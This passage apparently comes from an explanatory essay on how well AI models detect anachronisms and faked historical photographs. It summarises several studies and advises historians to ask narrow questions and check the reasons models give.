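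The models seem to fail because of what they focus on when the question is broad. Park and colleagues asked six models for a verdict and supporting evidence on a set of difficult pictures. The modern object appeared in 94 percent of the explanations for correct answers, but in only 8.5 percent of those for wrong ones. Historians should therefore ask narrow questions. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did this with generated pictures by checking for one listed anachronism at a time, though their method doesn't check for errors missing from the list.

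The comparison may favour Gemini, because the researchers used other Gemini models to choose and insert the objects. Gemini still led when they re-edited 432 pictures with an OpenAI model, but they kept the same objects. A greater limitation for historians is that the objects all date from after 1930 and are easy to name. Nobody seems to have tested whether models can find a wrong collar badge, a building that did not yet exist or the wrong railway ramp.

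The commercial models in this test date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably do better. Current models can also check a picture against facts about the event. In the tests by Yu and colleagues, Kimi K3 rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol accepted it because the light and terrain looked right. A model could use the fact that the SS had emptied Neuengamme before the British arrived to reject a joyful liberation scene there.

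However, their answers are too unstable to settle a case. When Kim and colleagues changed the practice pictures they gave the models, about a quarter of the verdicts on individual portraits changed at least once, partly because some models vary from one run to the next. The models' reasons tended to fit their verdicts, whether or not the verdicts were correct. But a specific reason is still more useful to a historian than a score of 0.88. If a model flags a helmet, the historian can look up when the army introduced it.
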